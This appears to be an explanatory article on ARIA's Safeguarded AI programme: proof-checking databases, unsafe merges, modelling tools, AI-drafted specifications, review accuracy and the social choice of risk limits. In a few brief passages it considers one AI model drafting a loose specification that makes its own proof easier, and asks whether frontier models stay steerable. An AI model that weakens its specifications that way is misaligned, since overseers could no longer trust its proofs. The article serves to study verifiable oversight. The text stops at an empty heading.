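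ARIA required all software to be available under two permissive open-source licences, MIT and Apache 2, and any patents to come with a pledge not to use them aggressively. It did so because the toolkit might eventually let many parties verify that AI systems comply with internationally agreed norms. A government is unlikely to rely on a rival's proof checker unless its own experts can inspect the code.

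Every team faced a "go/no-go" decision after 12 months. ARIA planned to judge the Backend teams at that point on how thoroughly they had collected and defined the requirements for implementing the Theory language, and did not require working software. The timetable helps explain this, because the reference definition of the language was not due until September 2026, about a year before the Backend work was to end. The teams' overall success would also depend on the needs of the Machine Learning teams, whose area ARIA later cancelled.

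The decision was due around June 2026, but ARIA's programme page still listed no result in November. In May, Ammann wrote that Tooling, the new name for the toolkit work, was fully funded and that the programme had moved £18m to it from the cancelled machine learning work. ARIA is therefore unlikely to have closed the whole Backend, though some teams may not have passed.

### A database for fleets of AI agents

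In the 2025 call, people and AI assistants would work on models together, much as programmers work with AI in code editors such as Cursor. Fifteen months later, Ammann made AI agents the main users, with many working at once. She argues that existing proof software was designed for humans and can't efficiently serve agents whose models and proofs may be several orders of magnitude larger than today's.

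Ammann's first proposed change is for the database to store the structure of its contents directly, as compilers do internally. In a text file, the demand edit is a few characters, and a program has to analyse the file to find out that 0.42 is a probability and which equations use it. With the structure stored, an agent could get an exact list of the certificates that depend on evening demand. She also expects language models to benefit from working directly with the structure, though this is less certain because they have learned mainly from text.

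Ammann also wants the database to treat proof checking as a form of constraint checking. An ordinary database can enforce simple rules, such as requiring a station at each end of every power line. Her database could also refuse the claim "the risk of a blackout is below 5%" unless it came with a proof that the checker accepted. Agents could then build on one another's theorems without trusting one another, provided the checker and its axioms were sound.

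This rule can't sensibly apply to every edit. The demand expert has evidence for 0.42 but no proof that the grid is still safe. If the database refused the new figure, its theorems would still hold, but they would describe a false model. Ammann says only that writes "can be" conditional on proofs, so the database could accept the new figure as version 18 with no proof attached. It could also keep the theorem "in version 17 of the model, the risk is at most 3.9%", which remains true. The operators could use the backup controller until an agent found the 3.7% proof.

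The database would check specifications incrementally, so adding a fact would not force it to recheck everything. Adding a fact to a mathematical library leaves the old proofs valid, but changing an assumption can invalidate them. A grid model therefore also needs a record of which results depend on which assumptions.

Ammann also wants many checks to run in parallel, close to the model and perhaps on the same machines as the AI that proposes the proofs. If an AI needs 300 attempts to find a proof and each check takes a minute, one checker would take five hours, while 300 checkers running in parallel would take one minute. The software would keep failed attempts and abandoned branches in the record and use counterexamples to guide the next round of search.

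Finally, each agent would read and write its own local copy, and changes would sync between copies later, so no agent would have to wait for another or for the network. But the copies have to be merged at some point, and a proof about one copy may not apply to the merged version.

### Two safe edits that are unsafe together

Suppose one agent's copy contains the demand edit, and another agent, starting from the same original, retires a reserve station. Without the station, a typical evening starts at level 3 instead of level 2. Each agent proves that the risk of a blackout in its own copy is below 5%. The exact risks are:

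| | Probability of a rise: 0.40 | Probability of a rise: 0.42 |
|---|---|---|
| Evening starts at level 2 | 2.2% | 3.7% |
| Evening starts at level 3 | 4.2% | 6.7% |

The merged model contains both edits, so its risk is 6.7% and it breaks the specification. Both proofs are correct, but each is about a model without the other edit. Adding the separate effects would also underestimate the risk, because the edits add 1.5 and 2.0 percentage points on their own but 4.5 together.

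Git, the version control system that most programmers use, compares text, so it would merge the two edits without reporting a conflict if they were in different parts of a file. When edits do conflict, Git handles structured material badly. Ink & Switch's *Tenfold* describes the same problem in video games, where developers who have changed the same scene must resolve the conflict line by line in a text version that hides the layout. Software that tracked the structure of the grid model would still miss the unsafe merge, because the merged model is well formed. To catch it, the software has to check the specification again.

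A merge must therefore be treated as a new write, with its own proof. Ammann wants merge conflicts to show which constraint the merged model violates, in this case the 5% limit. Someone must then drop one of the edits. The choice is easy here because the demand figure describes the world and the closure is a decision, but the software can't distinguish the two unless the model records the difference.

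Engineers can prevent some conflicts by dividing the safety margin in advance, which is another use of the assume-guarantee method. If a line has 60 megawatts to spare and two teams may each add up to 30, their edits are safe together and nobody needs to recheck the line. But neither team can add 40 megawatts, even if the other adds nothing. If a thousand agents shared the same margin equally, each could add only 60 kilowatts.

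Merging can also create things that don't exist. *Structured Version Control for Scientific Models* gives the example of two people who each add a new species to the same Petri net. The merged net should contain both species, even if nothing distinguishes them, and one way to ensure this is to give every addition a unique identifier. But if two engineers each enter the same new battery, the merged model will contain two batteries where the real grid has one. A valid proof about the model is then no use for the real grid if it relies on the extra battery.

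### The teams

ARIA's June 2026 project list names the Theory teams but no Backend teams, so most of the evidence about who is building this software comes from the organisations themselves. In *Rigorous engineering for the AI frontier*, the software company Obsidian Systems reports multi-year Safeguarded AI work for ARIA, covering both formal methods and the software that makes them usable, but doesn't name a product or specify its role.

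Zeroth Research, a non-profit in Birmingham, proposed closely related software in the Manifund proposal *Developing the software infrastructure to make AI systems safe, with formal guarantees*. The software would connect automated reasoning with machine learning tools and produce easy-to-check proofs about cyber-physical systems. The plan fits the Backend requirements well, but the software has not been released.

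CatColab is a web application from the Topos Institute for building mathematical models together. Topos announced the first version in *Introducing CatColab* (2024), four months before ARIA's call. ARIA funds Topos Research UK for a Theory project, and Ammann lists CatColab among the works that inform the programme. However, neither ARIA's project list nor Topos's posts on versions 0.4 and 0.5 mention ARIA funding for the software. CatColab is good evidence of what such a tool can do, whether or not it is formally a Backend project.

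### What CatColab can model and check

According to Topos Institute's *CatColab*, the institute wants anyone, "from citizen to scientist", to contribute what they know in words, diagrams or equations, and wants the software to combine the results almost automatically. The current tool supports several kinds of diagram, including causal loop diagrams, which show which quantities raise or lower others. Topos Institute's *CatColab v0.4* (2026) reports that by January 2026 the tool also supported Petri nets and could check whether a net can reach a given state.

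Suppose a district has two working transformers, one spare part and one repair crew. A failure turns a working transformer into a failed one. A repair needs a failed transformer, the spare part and the crew, and gives back a working transformer and the crew. The specification is that there must never be two failed transformers and no spare part. The net breaks this specification because it can reach that state in four steps: a failure, a repair that uses up the part, and two more failures.

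This is a safety check, but it gives only a yes-or-no answer. Almost any combination of failures is possible on a real grid, so engineers usually need to know how likely each one is. CatColab can run random simulations of a Petri net, but these don't prove an upper limit on a probability.

It can also turn a Petri net into differential equations. Under the usual rule, called mass action, each event happens at a rate proportional to the product of the quantities it uses. In a standard epidemic model, S is the number of people who can catch a disease, I the number infected and R the number recovered. The equations are

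S′ = −βSI

I′ = βSI − γI

R′ = γI

where β and γ set the speed of infection and recovery. Version 0.5 displays these equations beside the diagram, according to Topos Institute's *CatColab v0.5* (2026), so an expert can check that the drawing means what its author intended. It also allows versions of the rule in which the total is not conserved. In a grid model, that could represent a line that takes in 100 megawatt-hours and delivers 95.

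Users can put an existing model inside a larger one without rewriting it. Topos's example imports the epidemic model and adds a state V for vaccinated people, with a transition from S to V. If people are vaccinated at rate ν, the first equation becomes S′ = −βSI − νS, and the model gains the equation V′ = νS. An earlier example uses one predator-and-prey diagram twice, once for foxes and rabbits and once for rabbits and grass.

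These examples join models of the same kind, but Dalrymple also wanted to join models of different kinds. Physics is a particular gap, since a grid model needs equations for how power and heat move through cables. In July 2026, Cuffaro was still setting out how to connect CatColab to Decapodes, a separate program for simulating physical systems (*More Flexible Interfaces for Specifying Simulations of Systems in CatColab*).

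CatColab can also generate the definition of an SQL database from a diagram of its tables. Such a database can require every power line to have a station at each end, a simple check similar to the constraint checking that Ammann wants to extend to proofs. In May 2025, Topos Institute's *Growing the Topos tech team* still listed specifications and verification as future work. The reachability check is a start, but the posts on versions 0.4 and 0.5 do not describe limits on probability, stored certificates or writes that depend on a proof. Topos released version 0.6 in June 2026, and its blog listed no later release by early November.

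CatColab is closer to the Backend requirements in how it stores models. Users can edit a model at the same time and control who can access it. The underlying format, Automerge, automatically merges changes from separate copies. Before ARIA's call, Topos had also begun work on merging at the level of a model's structure. *Structure-aware version control via observational bridge types* (Topos Institute, 2024) proposes one method, based on an experimental proof assistant called Narya.

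Automerge can make every copy of a model agree, but it doesn't check whether the model is safe. Before version 0.5, a bug in the text editor could also corrupt a stored document so badly that nobody could open it. Topos reports that the bug is fixed and that it now has better ways to detect corruption, but the introductory notes in a public copy of the *CatColab* code still include a warning not to store anything critical or sensitive.

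## How experts and AI write and review specifications together

No program can reject a faulty specification the way the proof checker rejects a faulty proof. The Microsoft researcher Lahiri points out in *Intent Formalization* (2026) that only the user can say whether a specification is correct, because only the user knows what they wanted. "Intent formalization" is his name for turning informal wishes into specifications that a computer can check. Ammann lists his article among the works that inform the programme. She wants people to concentrate on reviewing specifications and assumptions, because she expects these to make up most of the trust base.

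The Interfaces teams build the tools for this work. In its 2025 call, ARIA asked for tools that cover the whole life of a specification, from finding out what people want to monitoring whether live data still fit the model.

### From a sentence to a formula

Suppose a hospital's chief electrician says the hospital must not be without power for more than a minute if the mains fail. An AI assistant should ask questions before it writes the specification. Does "the hospital" include the laundry, or only the operating theatres and intensive care? Does the one-minute limit apply to each interruption or to all of them together? The electrician may also be assuming things too obvious to mention, such as that somebody refuels the backup generator.

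ARIA's *HASH* (2026) is an interview with the software company that leads the Interfaces work. In it, chief executive Dei Vilkinsons says most of the important things in such problems tend to be unstated. His colleague Ciaran Morinan adds that two people can take a while to discover that they mean completely different things by "model" or "specification".

People may also instruct an AI differently from a colleague. *Compass vs Railway Tracks* (2026) compared informal specifications that people wrote for a human with ones they wrote for an AI. In one pair, the version for the human focused on high-level goals, like a compass. The "railway tracks" in the title appear to refer to the version for the AI. If the electrician gives only specific instructions, such as "start the generator within 60 seconds", without saying that the goal is to keep the ventilators running, the assistant has no reason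 to ask what should happen if the generator starts and stops again.

The assistant's first draft might be:

P ≥ 0.999 ( always: if the mains fail, then the hospital has power within 60 seconds )

with "the hospital" defined as the theatres and intensive care, and "always" covering one year.

Ammann wants people to be able to move freely between informal and formal versions, and between text and diagrams. The electrician might prefer a Petri net in which a token moves from "mains" to "no power" and then to "generator running". If no arrow leads back from "generator running" to "no power", a running generator can never fail in the model, and the electrician can see this at once. But the diagram shows the 60 seconds and the 99.9% only as numbers, and their exact meaning is easier to find in the text.

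One experimental language, alifib, removes the separation between the two, because its programs are diagrams. The ARIA SgAI Notebook, where the programme's teams publish working notes, describes a web page that shows an editor, an interactive session and a live diagram side by side. Each wire carries a value exactly once, which suits things that can be used only once, such as a spare part. A run of a program is also a diagram, with one more dimension, so people can study a system's behaviour in the same form as the system. But users have to understand multidimensional diagrams, so alifib is more likely to help the Theory teams than the electrician.

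### Testing the draft on cases

The electrician can judge particular events more easily than she can judge a formula. The table compares her verdicts on five possible evenings with the results of applying three drafts of the specification. Draft 1 is the formula above. Draft 2 requires that no interruption last more than 60 seconds. Draft 3 allows the hospital to be without power for at most 60 seconds in any hour.

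| What happens between 18:00 and 19:00 | Electrician | Draft 1 | Draft 2 | Draft 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mains fail, and the generator starts after 30 seconds and keeps running | Acceptable | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| The mains fail, and the generator starts after 5 minutes | Unacceptable | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |
| The mains fail, and the generator starts after 30 seconds, stops a second later and stays off | Unacceptable | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
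| The mains fail, and the power is off for 59 seconds and on for 1, over and over | Unacceptable | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |
| A planned test cuts the power twice, for 40 seconds each time | Acceptable | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |

Lahiri measures program specifications in a similar way. A specification is sound on a set of tests if it accepts every correct result. Its completeness is the share of wrong results it rejects. Software produces these wrong results by altering the correct ones. By these measures, draft 1 is sound but only one third complete, draft 2 is sound and two thirds complete, and draft 3 rejects every wrong result but is unsound because it also rejects the planned test.

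A fourth draft could keep the limit of 60 seconds per interruption and allow 120 seconds in total per hour. It agrees with the electrician on all five evenings, but it now also allows two unplanned interruptions of 55 seconds each, although the electrician agreed only to planned tests. Lahiri lists this as an open problem for changes to software, where a request such as "add caching" specifies what should change but leaves people to work out what should stay the same. The assistant could instead exclude planned tests from the total, but then somebody would have to define "planned".

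The scores also depend on which cases people or software think of. None of the five evenings includes a broken cable inside the hospital that cuts off one theatre while the others have power, so the table doesn't show that "the hospital has power" is ambiguous. Useful wrong cases are also harder to produce for trajectories than for a program's output. An altered list of numbers is still a list, but an altered trajectory might be physically impossible, such as a generator running without fuel, and the electrician would learn nothing useful from it.

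Random evenings would rarely show the electrician an unusual fault, so it is better to search for evenings on which two drafts give different results. TiCoder, a research tool that Lahiri describes, does this for programs. It generates several programs from the same request, finds inputs for which their outputs differ, and asks the user which output is right. If a request has 16 possible readings and each answer rules out half of those remaining, four answers leave only one. But if all 16 contain the same mistake, it causes no difference in the outputs, so the user is never asked about it.

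Once the specification is in use, a monitor checks whether the data still fit the model. Suppose the proof assumes that the generator starts too slowly on 1% of attempts, and staff test it 50 times a year. If the monitor raises an alarm after three slow starts in a year, it will give a false alarm in about 1.4% of years. But if the true rate is 5%, it will miss the problem in 54% of years. Raising the alarm after two slow starts would reduce missed problems to 28% of years, but increase false alarms to 9%. Someone has to weigh false alarms against missed problems, so the alarm threshold needs human review too.

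The monitor also can't detect whether the specification matches what the electrician meant. If the hospital keeps to draft 1 and the generator keeps stopping as often as the model predicts, the data will fit the model perfectly even if draft 1 is wrong.

### The assistants in the 2024 plan and their replacements

Dalrymple's 2024 plan included AI assistants built for modelling. They would extract parameters from data and engineering drawings, draft models from scientific papers, and debate the components of a model. For the hospital, an assistant might read the size of the fuel tank off a drawing, estimate starting times from maintenance records, and turn a paper on diesel engines into a model of how cold weather delays starting. In a debate, one AI system might defend this model while another attacked it, and a person would decide which had the better case. The electrician might not notice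 that the model left out the engine heater, but could easily judge an argument about it.

This work belonged to the Machine Learning area, which ARIA described as using frontier AI to help experts build mathematical models and to train verifiable systems. Since the cancellation, general-purpose models have done the drafting. According to HASH's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the programme no longer treats fine-tuning frontier models as necessary for using the mathematical toolkit. HASH still thinks the original question about modelling matters and continues to research it independently.

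General-purpose models can probably do much of what Dalrymple wanted. But a team that drafts specifications with the strongest model available gives up his precaution of keeping the assistants at roughly human level. The team may also use the same model to draft the specification and to search for the proof, and a looser specification makes the proof easier to find.

Ammann partly recognises this problem. Her approach assumes that AI agents can help a great deal without people having to trust them blindly, but she says how much they help will depend on how aligned and reliable they are. She lists as an open question whether the programme should assume that frontier models will remain "reasonably steerable through 2030".

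### What the funded teams have built

HASH calls its Interfaces project UHURA, after the translator in *Star Trek*. Its best-documented tool is Petrinaut, a free Petri net editor that runs in a web browser. HASH's *Text-to-simulation* (2026) explains how the editor's AI assistant works. The user describes a system in ordinary language, and the assistant asks about its main states and events, what the user wants to measure, and which "what if" questions matter. If the user isn't sure, the assistant makes educated guesses that the user can refine later. It then draws the net, writes the code behind it, reads the editor's error messages and corrects anything that doesn't compile. The user can then run simulations and edit or approve the diagram.

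HASH says this self-correction makes the assistant reliable, but it can catch only errors that the editor detects. For example, a model in which the generator never stops would still compile. HASH claims that experts can have a working model in minutes instead of days, but gives no figures for how often the models are right. The assistant's guesses are a particular risk. If the diagram gives a starting time of 20 seconds, a reviewer needs to know whether that figure came from the electrician or the manufacturer, or whether the assistant guessed it. Ammann asks for tools that let people inspect where such choices came from.

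Petrinaut uses an extended kind of Petri net. In ARIA SgAI Notebook's *SDCPNs* (2026), HASH explains that tokens can carry data, such as the amount of fuel in a generator, and that the data can change continuously while a token stays in one place. A transition can have a guard, which is a condition that must be true before it fires. It can also fire at random, with a probability of about

λ(x) dt

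in a short time dt, where x is the token's data. For example, λ could be the rate at which a generator fails, and could rise with the engine's wear. A battery's differential equation and a generator's random failures can therefore share one model.

The extra detail makes proofs harder. HASH says reachability checks do not apply directly once tokens carry real-valued data, because software can no longer list every state. Reviewers must then rely on simulations or statistical methods that estimate the probability of rare events.

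A second HASH tool, Brunch, focuses on the interview. It uses Anthropic's models to turn a rough idea into a structured specification, in stages covering grounding, design, requirements and acceptance criteria. In the notes to *Brunch*, the developers call it immature and do not yet recommend using it.

*SgAI monorepo*, the programme's shared code repository, lists further designs in progress, including ways to elicit specifications and to show the differences between two Petri nets. Simplified views of nets are only planned so far. They will matter because a supply chain that looks like ten steps may really have 50 steps and 20 branches, according to Vilkinsons, and different users need different levels of detail. But a simplified view can hide a branch that contains a mistake.

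The research lab Ink & Switch is building GAIOS, a shared platform for the teams' modelling tools. An electrician, a mathematician and an AI assistant could use it to edit the same specification in different tools and look back through its history. Ink & Switch's *Introducing GAIOS* also describes a prototype menu for inviting collaborators and changing their permissions, meant to feel like sharing a Google Doc. In Manifund's *Collaboration infrastructure for safeguarding AI*, the lab says it joined because Dalrymple recognised that people need version control and a reviewable history to work with collaborators they don't trust. The lab also thinks the programme as a whole will probably fall short of some of its goals.

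Longterm Wiki, a secondary source, lists a third Interfaces project, *Safeguarded Collaboration with AI Agents in a Type-Theoretic Computational Environment*, led by Cyrus Omar, Andrew Blinn and Thomas Porter at the University of Michigan. The title suggests an editor that type-checks an AI's suggestions. The wiki dates the grant to September 2024, five months before ARIA's call, so at least the date is doubtful. However, the programme's repository credits some of its output to Omar's group, the Future of Programming Lab.

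### How good AI-written specifications are

The research Lahiri surveys is encouraging, but it doesn't establish how often today's models turn an intention into a correct specification. Most of it uses benchmark problems in software, and some uses models now several generations old.

In one study, language models wrote postconditions (conditions that a program's output must meet) for code with known bugs from large Java projects. The postconditions caught one in eight of the bugs, including some that Daikon, an established tool, missed. This figure doesn't measure how often the models wrote correct specifications, because a correct postcondition may have nothing to do with the bug. GPT-4 wrote substantially sounder and more complete postconditions than GPT-3.5, so newer models can probably do better.

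Another system, 3DGen, used several AI agents to turn the written standards for 20 network formats into formal specifications. Other software then generated code that provably follows those specifications. The models had much more to work with than the electrician's sentence provides, because they started from published standards and wrote in a language designed for such formats.

Lahiri reports that language models struggle with definitions that refer to themselves and with statements about "all" or "some" objects. The programme's specifications need such statements, and often probabilities and time limits as well. None of the experiments he describes tests whether an AI can write a probabilistic specification for a physical system.

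Better models won't remove ambiguity from users' requests. Lahiri gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. The user may want to keep one copy of each number (1, 2, 3, 4) or drop any number that appeared twice (1, 3, 4). A typical model writes code for the first reading. If the user meant the second, the model can find out only by asking or from something else the user has said.

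### Whether people notice a wrong one

Even specialists approve specifications that are too weak. Lahiri describes one that GPT-4 wrote for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. It required the result to contain only elements found in both lists, with no duplicates. Expert reviewers labelled it "strong", but a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The specification should also have required the result to include every common element. Automated tests found this mistake and others that the reviewers had missed. In total, the tests found three wrongly labelled specifications and two that copying errors had made inconsistent. Lahiri doesn't say how many specifications the reviewers examined, so these figures don't give an error rate.

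People seem to do better with examples. In a small controlled study of TiCoder, 15 professional developers judged whether AI-written code was correct. They were right 40% of the time without the tool and 84% with it. They also found the work significantly less mentally tiring with the tool, and most preferred using it.

This supports the idea of showing the electrician evenings instead of formulas, but the participants were programmers judging short programs. An accuracy of 84% would also be too low for a safety specification. A reviewer who judged each of ten clauses independently with that accuracy would get all ten right only 17% of the time.

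HASH's published model of a truck fleet shows what different reviewers might notice. HASH built the model to help plan maintenance and describes it in ARIA SgAI Notebook. The description contains at least two mistakes and one doubtful assumption.

The first mistake is HASH's statement that an EU regulation limits drivers to nine hours of continuous driving. Nine hours is the normal limit for a day, and drivers must take a 45-minute break after four and a half hours of driving. The model's motorway route is 420 kilometres, which takes about four hours and 40 minutes at 90 kilometres per hour, so the driver would need a break that HASH's description doesn't mention. A transport manager would probably notice this immediately, but a mathematician might not.

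The second is in the guard, which prevents a truck from leaving once its driving hours exceed the limit. As HASH describes it, the guard checks only the hours driven before the trip. A driver who has already driven eight hours could therefore leave on the motorway route and finish having driven 12 hours and 40 minutes. A manager might approve the rule "no dispatch above the legal limit" but would object to a sample trajectory that showed such a day.

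The doubtful assumption is that a truck's breakdown rate depends only on whichever of its brakes, engine and tyres is in the worst condition. If the three fail independently, their rates should be added. For three equally worn parts, each with a 1% chance of failing per day, the total is about 3%, but the model's rule gives 1%. HASH may have chosen its rates to allow for this. If it didn't, a sample trajectory wouldn't reveal the problem, because a truck that breaks down a third as often as it should looks normal on any one day. Finding it would take a statistician or a comparison with real breakdown records.

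Experts who aren't mathematicians can audit part of a specification if the software shows them its consequences in terms they know. They can correct facts and judge individual cases, but they are much less likely to find a wrong probability or a fault that appears only in cases nobody shows them.

Somebody also has to review a model's assumptions. HASH's model of a chip factory leaves out the practice of splitting a batch to rework the damaged part. This omission could change which scenario comes out best, although HASH says comparisons between scenarios remain valid because they all share it. Suppose the factory loses 10 batches a month to downtime with frequent maintenance and 12 to contamination with infrequent maintenance. Frequent maintenance is better without splitting, but if splitting can save a third of the contaminated output, infrequent maintenance loses only 8 batches and becomes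 the better choice.

The number of specifications is also a problem. Ammann hopes that a small team can oversee a much larger fleet of AI agents. If the agents propose 1,000 changes to specifications in a day and each takes five minutes to review, the team would need about 83 hours to review them all. Lahiri suggests focusing on a few properties that cover a whole module of software, since one of these can replace hundreds of specifications for individual functions. He also wants to rank specifications by how many bugs they are likely to prevent, but researchers don't yet have a scalable way to do this.

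### What user reviews can measure

ARIA decided to judge the Interfaces teams by reviews from the programme's other teams, who would rate the tools for relevance, usefulness and performance. After 12 months, it would assess whether the Interfaces teams could identify, design and test a small set of interfaces.

User reviews are a sensible way to find out whether a tool is slow, confusing or unneeded, but they can't show whether it leads to correct specifications. A user who has approved a wrong specification doesn't know it's wrong, and may rate the tool highly because the work went quickly. In addition, most of the reviewers would be researchers and software developers, who can read mathematics that the electrician can't.

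The TiCoder study measured both preference and accuracy, which agreed in that case but may not always. The programme could test its own tools in a similar way by planting mistakes in half of a set of specifications and asking engineers to review the whole set, some with the new tools and some without. The share of mistakes they found would measure how well they can audit, and the number of correct specifications they rejected would show whether they had simply become more suspicious. The truck model could supply the first three questions.

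## Who decides what risk is acceptable

A specification can be unfair even if it expresses exactly what its writers intended. Suppose the grid runs short of power on the coldest evenings, so the dispatcher has to cut off some households. The specification limits the loss to an average of two hours per household per year. The dispatcher can meet this limit by cutting off each of ten equal districts for two hours, or by cutting off the poorest district for 20 hours and the others never. The proof is valid either way, but in the second case the people in the poorest district bear the whole risk without ever having agreed to it.

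The limit also favours some people over others. A limit of one hour would require more reserve stations, and everyone would pay for them. A family with a dialysis machine at home would gladly pay, while a family with its own battery might not. The world model can predict what each limit would cost, but it can't determine whose preference should prevail. Ammann wants the people affected by such choices to see them as legitimate.

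Developers of frontier models mostly decide for themselves what risk is acceptable. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) describes the companies' danger thresholds as ad hoc and with limited justification, and finds that they differ even in which risks they cover. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), companies also tend to judge each risk separately and often don't explain how they would judge the total. For example, ten independent risks that each just meet a limit of one in ten thousand add up to a total risk of almost one in a thousand.

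### What the Sociotechnical call asked for

In October 2024, Dalrymple invited economists, lawyers, and social and political scientists to work on these questions. He offered £3.4m to between two and six teams, for up to 18 months from March 2025. He also planned a £1m second phase to evaluate the programme's effects on society, and expected to open its call for proposals around late 2026. Ammann's May 2026 account of the Sociotechnical work doesn't mention a second phase.

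Dalrymple wanted tools to help representative groups deliberate about specifications and acceptable risks. He also wanted mathematical methods of bargaining for cases where people's goals can't be reconciled, and asked how to determine a society's risk curve. These curves, common in nuclear power and aviation, plot how often accidents happen against how many people they kill. A society might accept one accident with at least one death every 1,000 years, and one with at least 100 deaths every 100,000 years. Unlike the harm formula, a curve sets a separate limit for each size of accident. People would have to decide how steep it should be. If they accepted an accident with at least 100 deaths only once every 10 million years, they would be treating one large accident as much worse than 100 small ones.

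The call also covered decisions about whether to go ahead with a deployment, a release, a publication, or an experiment that might leak powerful malware. Dalrymple wanted procedures that a research organisation could write into its bylaws. He expected the organisation running the Machine Learning work to adopt them, and suggested that the Sociotechnical teams could stress-test its governance. ARIA then cancelled the Machine Learning area, which left the procedures without their intended first user.

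ARIA chose six teams:

| Project | Leaders |
|---|---|
| Aggregating safety preferences for AI systems | Markus Brill, University of Warwick (now Oxford) |
| Deliberative AI specifications and infrastructure | Aviv Ovadya, AI & Democracy Foundation |
| Law-following AI | Cullen O'Keefe, Institute for Law & AI |
| Privacy-preserving AI safety verification | Pascal Berrang and Mirco Giacobbe, University of Birmingham; Yang Zhang, CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security |
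| AI-enabled governance models for AI research organisations | Alex Petropoulos, Centre for Future Generations |
| Field building for better formal models of society | Joe Edelman and Ryan Lowe, Meaning Alignment Institute |

### Bargaining over a limit

The call doesn't prescribe a bargaining formula. The mathematician John Nash proposed the best-known one in 1950. It calculates how much more each side would get from a deal than without one, multiplies these gains together, and selects the deal with the largest product.

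Suppose the grid's operator and the residents are negotiating a risk limit r, on a scale from 0 (no risk) to 1 (the highest limit anyone would consider). A looser limit saves the operator money, so a deal is worth r to the operator. It is worth 1 − r² to the residents, who mind a little risk only slightly but mind each further increase more. If either side refuses, both get 0. The product

r(1 − r²)

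is largest when r is 1/√3, or about 0.58. The operator then gets 0.58 and the residents get 0.67.

With the product, the two sides' gains don't have to be in the same units. Counting the operator's gain in pence instead of pounds multiplies every product by 100 and leaves the best r unchanged. With a sum, changing the units can change the best limit. Adding the two gains gives a limit of 0.5, but if the operator's gain counts double, the best limit is 1 and the residents get nothing.

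The drawback is that the result depends on what each side could get without a deal. If the operator could earn 0.3 by selling its power abroad, the product becomes (r − 0.3)(1 − r²), and the limit rises to about 0.69. The residents' share falls to 0.53, although the grid is no different and blackouts are just as harmful.

| Operator's result without a deal | Residents' result without a deal | Nash's limit |
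|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.58 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| 0 | −0.3 | 0.66 |

In the third row, the residents have batteries and can manage fairly well without a deal. In the last row, their old grid is failing and they badly need a deal, so they have to accept more risk. A safety limit should protect people who have no good alternative, even if such pressure may be tolerable when two companies negotiate a price. A regulator could require both sides to bargain as if they would get 0 without a deal, but its choice of that starting point would then largely determine the limit.

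### Votes and vetoes

Social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, offers other methods. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment* (2024), which Dalrymple cites in the call, argues that the field is well suited to handling conflicting human input to AI.

A simple method is to ask everyone for their preferred risk limit and take the median. Nobody can pull the result towards themselves by exaggerating, and people with better alternatives elsewhere don't get extra votes. But if 51 people out of 100 want a limit of 0.7 and 49 want 0.1, the median is 0.7 and the 49 have no influence.

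Brill's team has worked on protecting such minorities. Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, ask which options a society can be said to consent to, and leave the final choice among them to a later step. Each person ranks the options and marks the acceptable ones. Under the rule they call the disapproval veto core, a group of s people out of n can block an option if

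every member finds it unacceptable, and

the options that every member prefers to it make up more than 1 − s/n of the total

Suppose 100 residents are judging ten dispatch plans, and 25 of them live beside a diesel station. Those 25 can block a plan if they all find it unacceptable and all prefer more than 75% of the plans to it, which here means at least eight. If they rank the plans the same way and find the bottom two unacceptable, they can block both, even if the other 75 residents would approve them in a majority vote.

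The rule also limits the influence of a strong outside option. Suppose the residents have nine tenths of the votes on the risk limit and the operator has one tenth. The residents accept limits up to 0.4 and can block everything above that. The operator could earn 0.3 elsewhere, so it finds limits below 0.3 unacceptable, but with a tenth of the votes it can block only those below 0.1. It could block no more even if its outside option rose to 0.6. Limits from 0.1 to 0.4 therefore have consent. If the two sides used Nash's formula to choose within that range, they would choose 0.4 in all four rows of the table.

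This is a good reply to the objection, but an operator with a better offer can still leave unless the law requires it to serve the area. The outcome also depends heavily on how votes are allocated. If the operator had half of them, the residents could block only limits above 0.5. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) think people should settle such weights democratically too, for instance through a deliberative council with expert advisers. They leave open who counts as a stakeholder.

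The veto core can also admit options that hardly anyone likes, because the objectors may not agree on what would be better. Dong and colleagues prefer a version that compares the size of the blocking group with the number of people who approve of the option, instead of with the whole electorate. The 25 neighbours of the diesel station are a third as many as the 75 approvers, so under this version they can block the three worst plans. If more people reject a plan than approve of it, the objectors can always block it.

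The researchers tested these rules on five data sets. In 50 of 319 votes on AI answers to ethical questions, simple majority approval let through an option that a minority should have been able to block. It did the same in 37 of 60 votes on who should receive a kidney. The original veto core admitted options that fewer than half the voters approved in 52 of the 319 votes and in all 60 kidney votes. The preferred version made neither mistake, as the mathematics guaranteed, so the useful finding is how often the simpler rules fail.

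None of the data sets concerns risk limits. Dong and colleagues also assume that people vote honestly, but a group that pretends to find more options unacceptable may be able to block more of them. Baum (2024) warns in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* that people's values can also be manipulated as they form, before anyone combines them. For example, an operator might advertise heavily to make blackouts seem harmless.

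### Deliberation before the vote

Most people have never considered whether a one in ten thousand chance of a blackout is acceptable, so they would be guessing if they voted on it without preparation. Ovadya's team at the AI & Democracy Foundation is working on this problem, and the foundation says it designs deliberative processes for defining formal safety specifications and studies how to build democratic accountability into AI organisations. Its short descriptions of the two projects don't include results.

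Before the funding began, *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) proposed a scale for judging how democratic a decision about AI is. Bachmann and colleagues describe the scale as running from minimal consultation to substantial collective control, and point out that it doesn't cover which decisions should be democratic.

The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, considers the conflict between scale and quality the central difficulty. Referendums and online consultations reach many people, but not in much depth. A hundred residents could spend several weekends learning what a specification means, but a whole country could not. Even the hundred could not meet again every time an AI agent proposed a change. They could agree on limits and leave the details to engineers, but somebody would then have to judge whether each change stayed within those limits.

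### Taking the limits from the law

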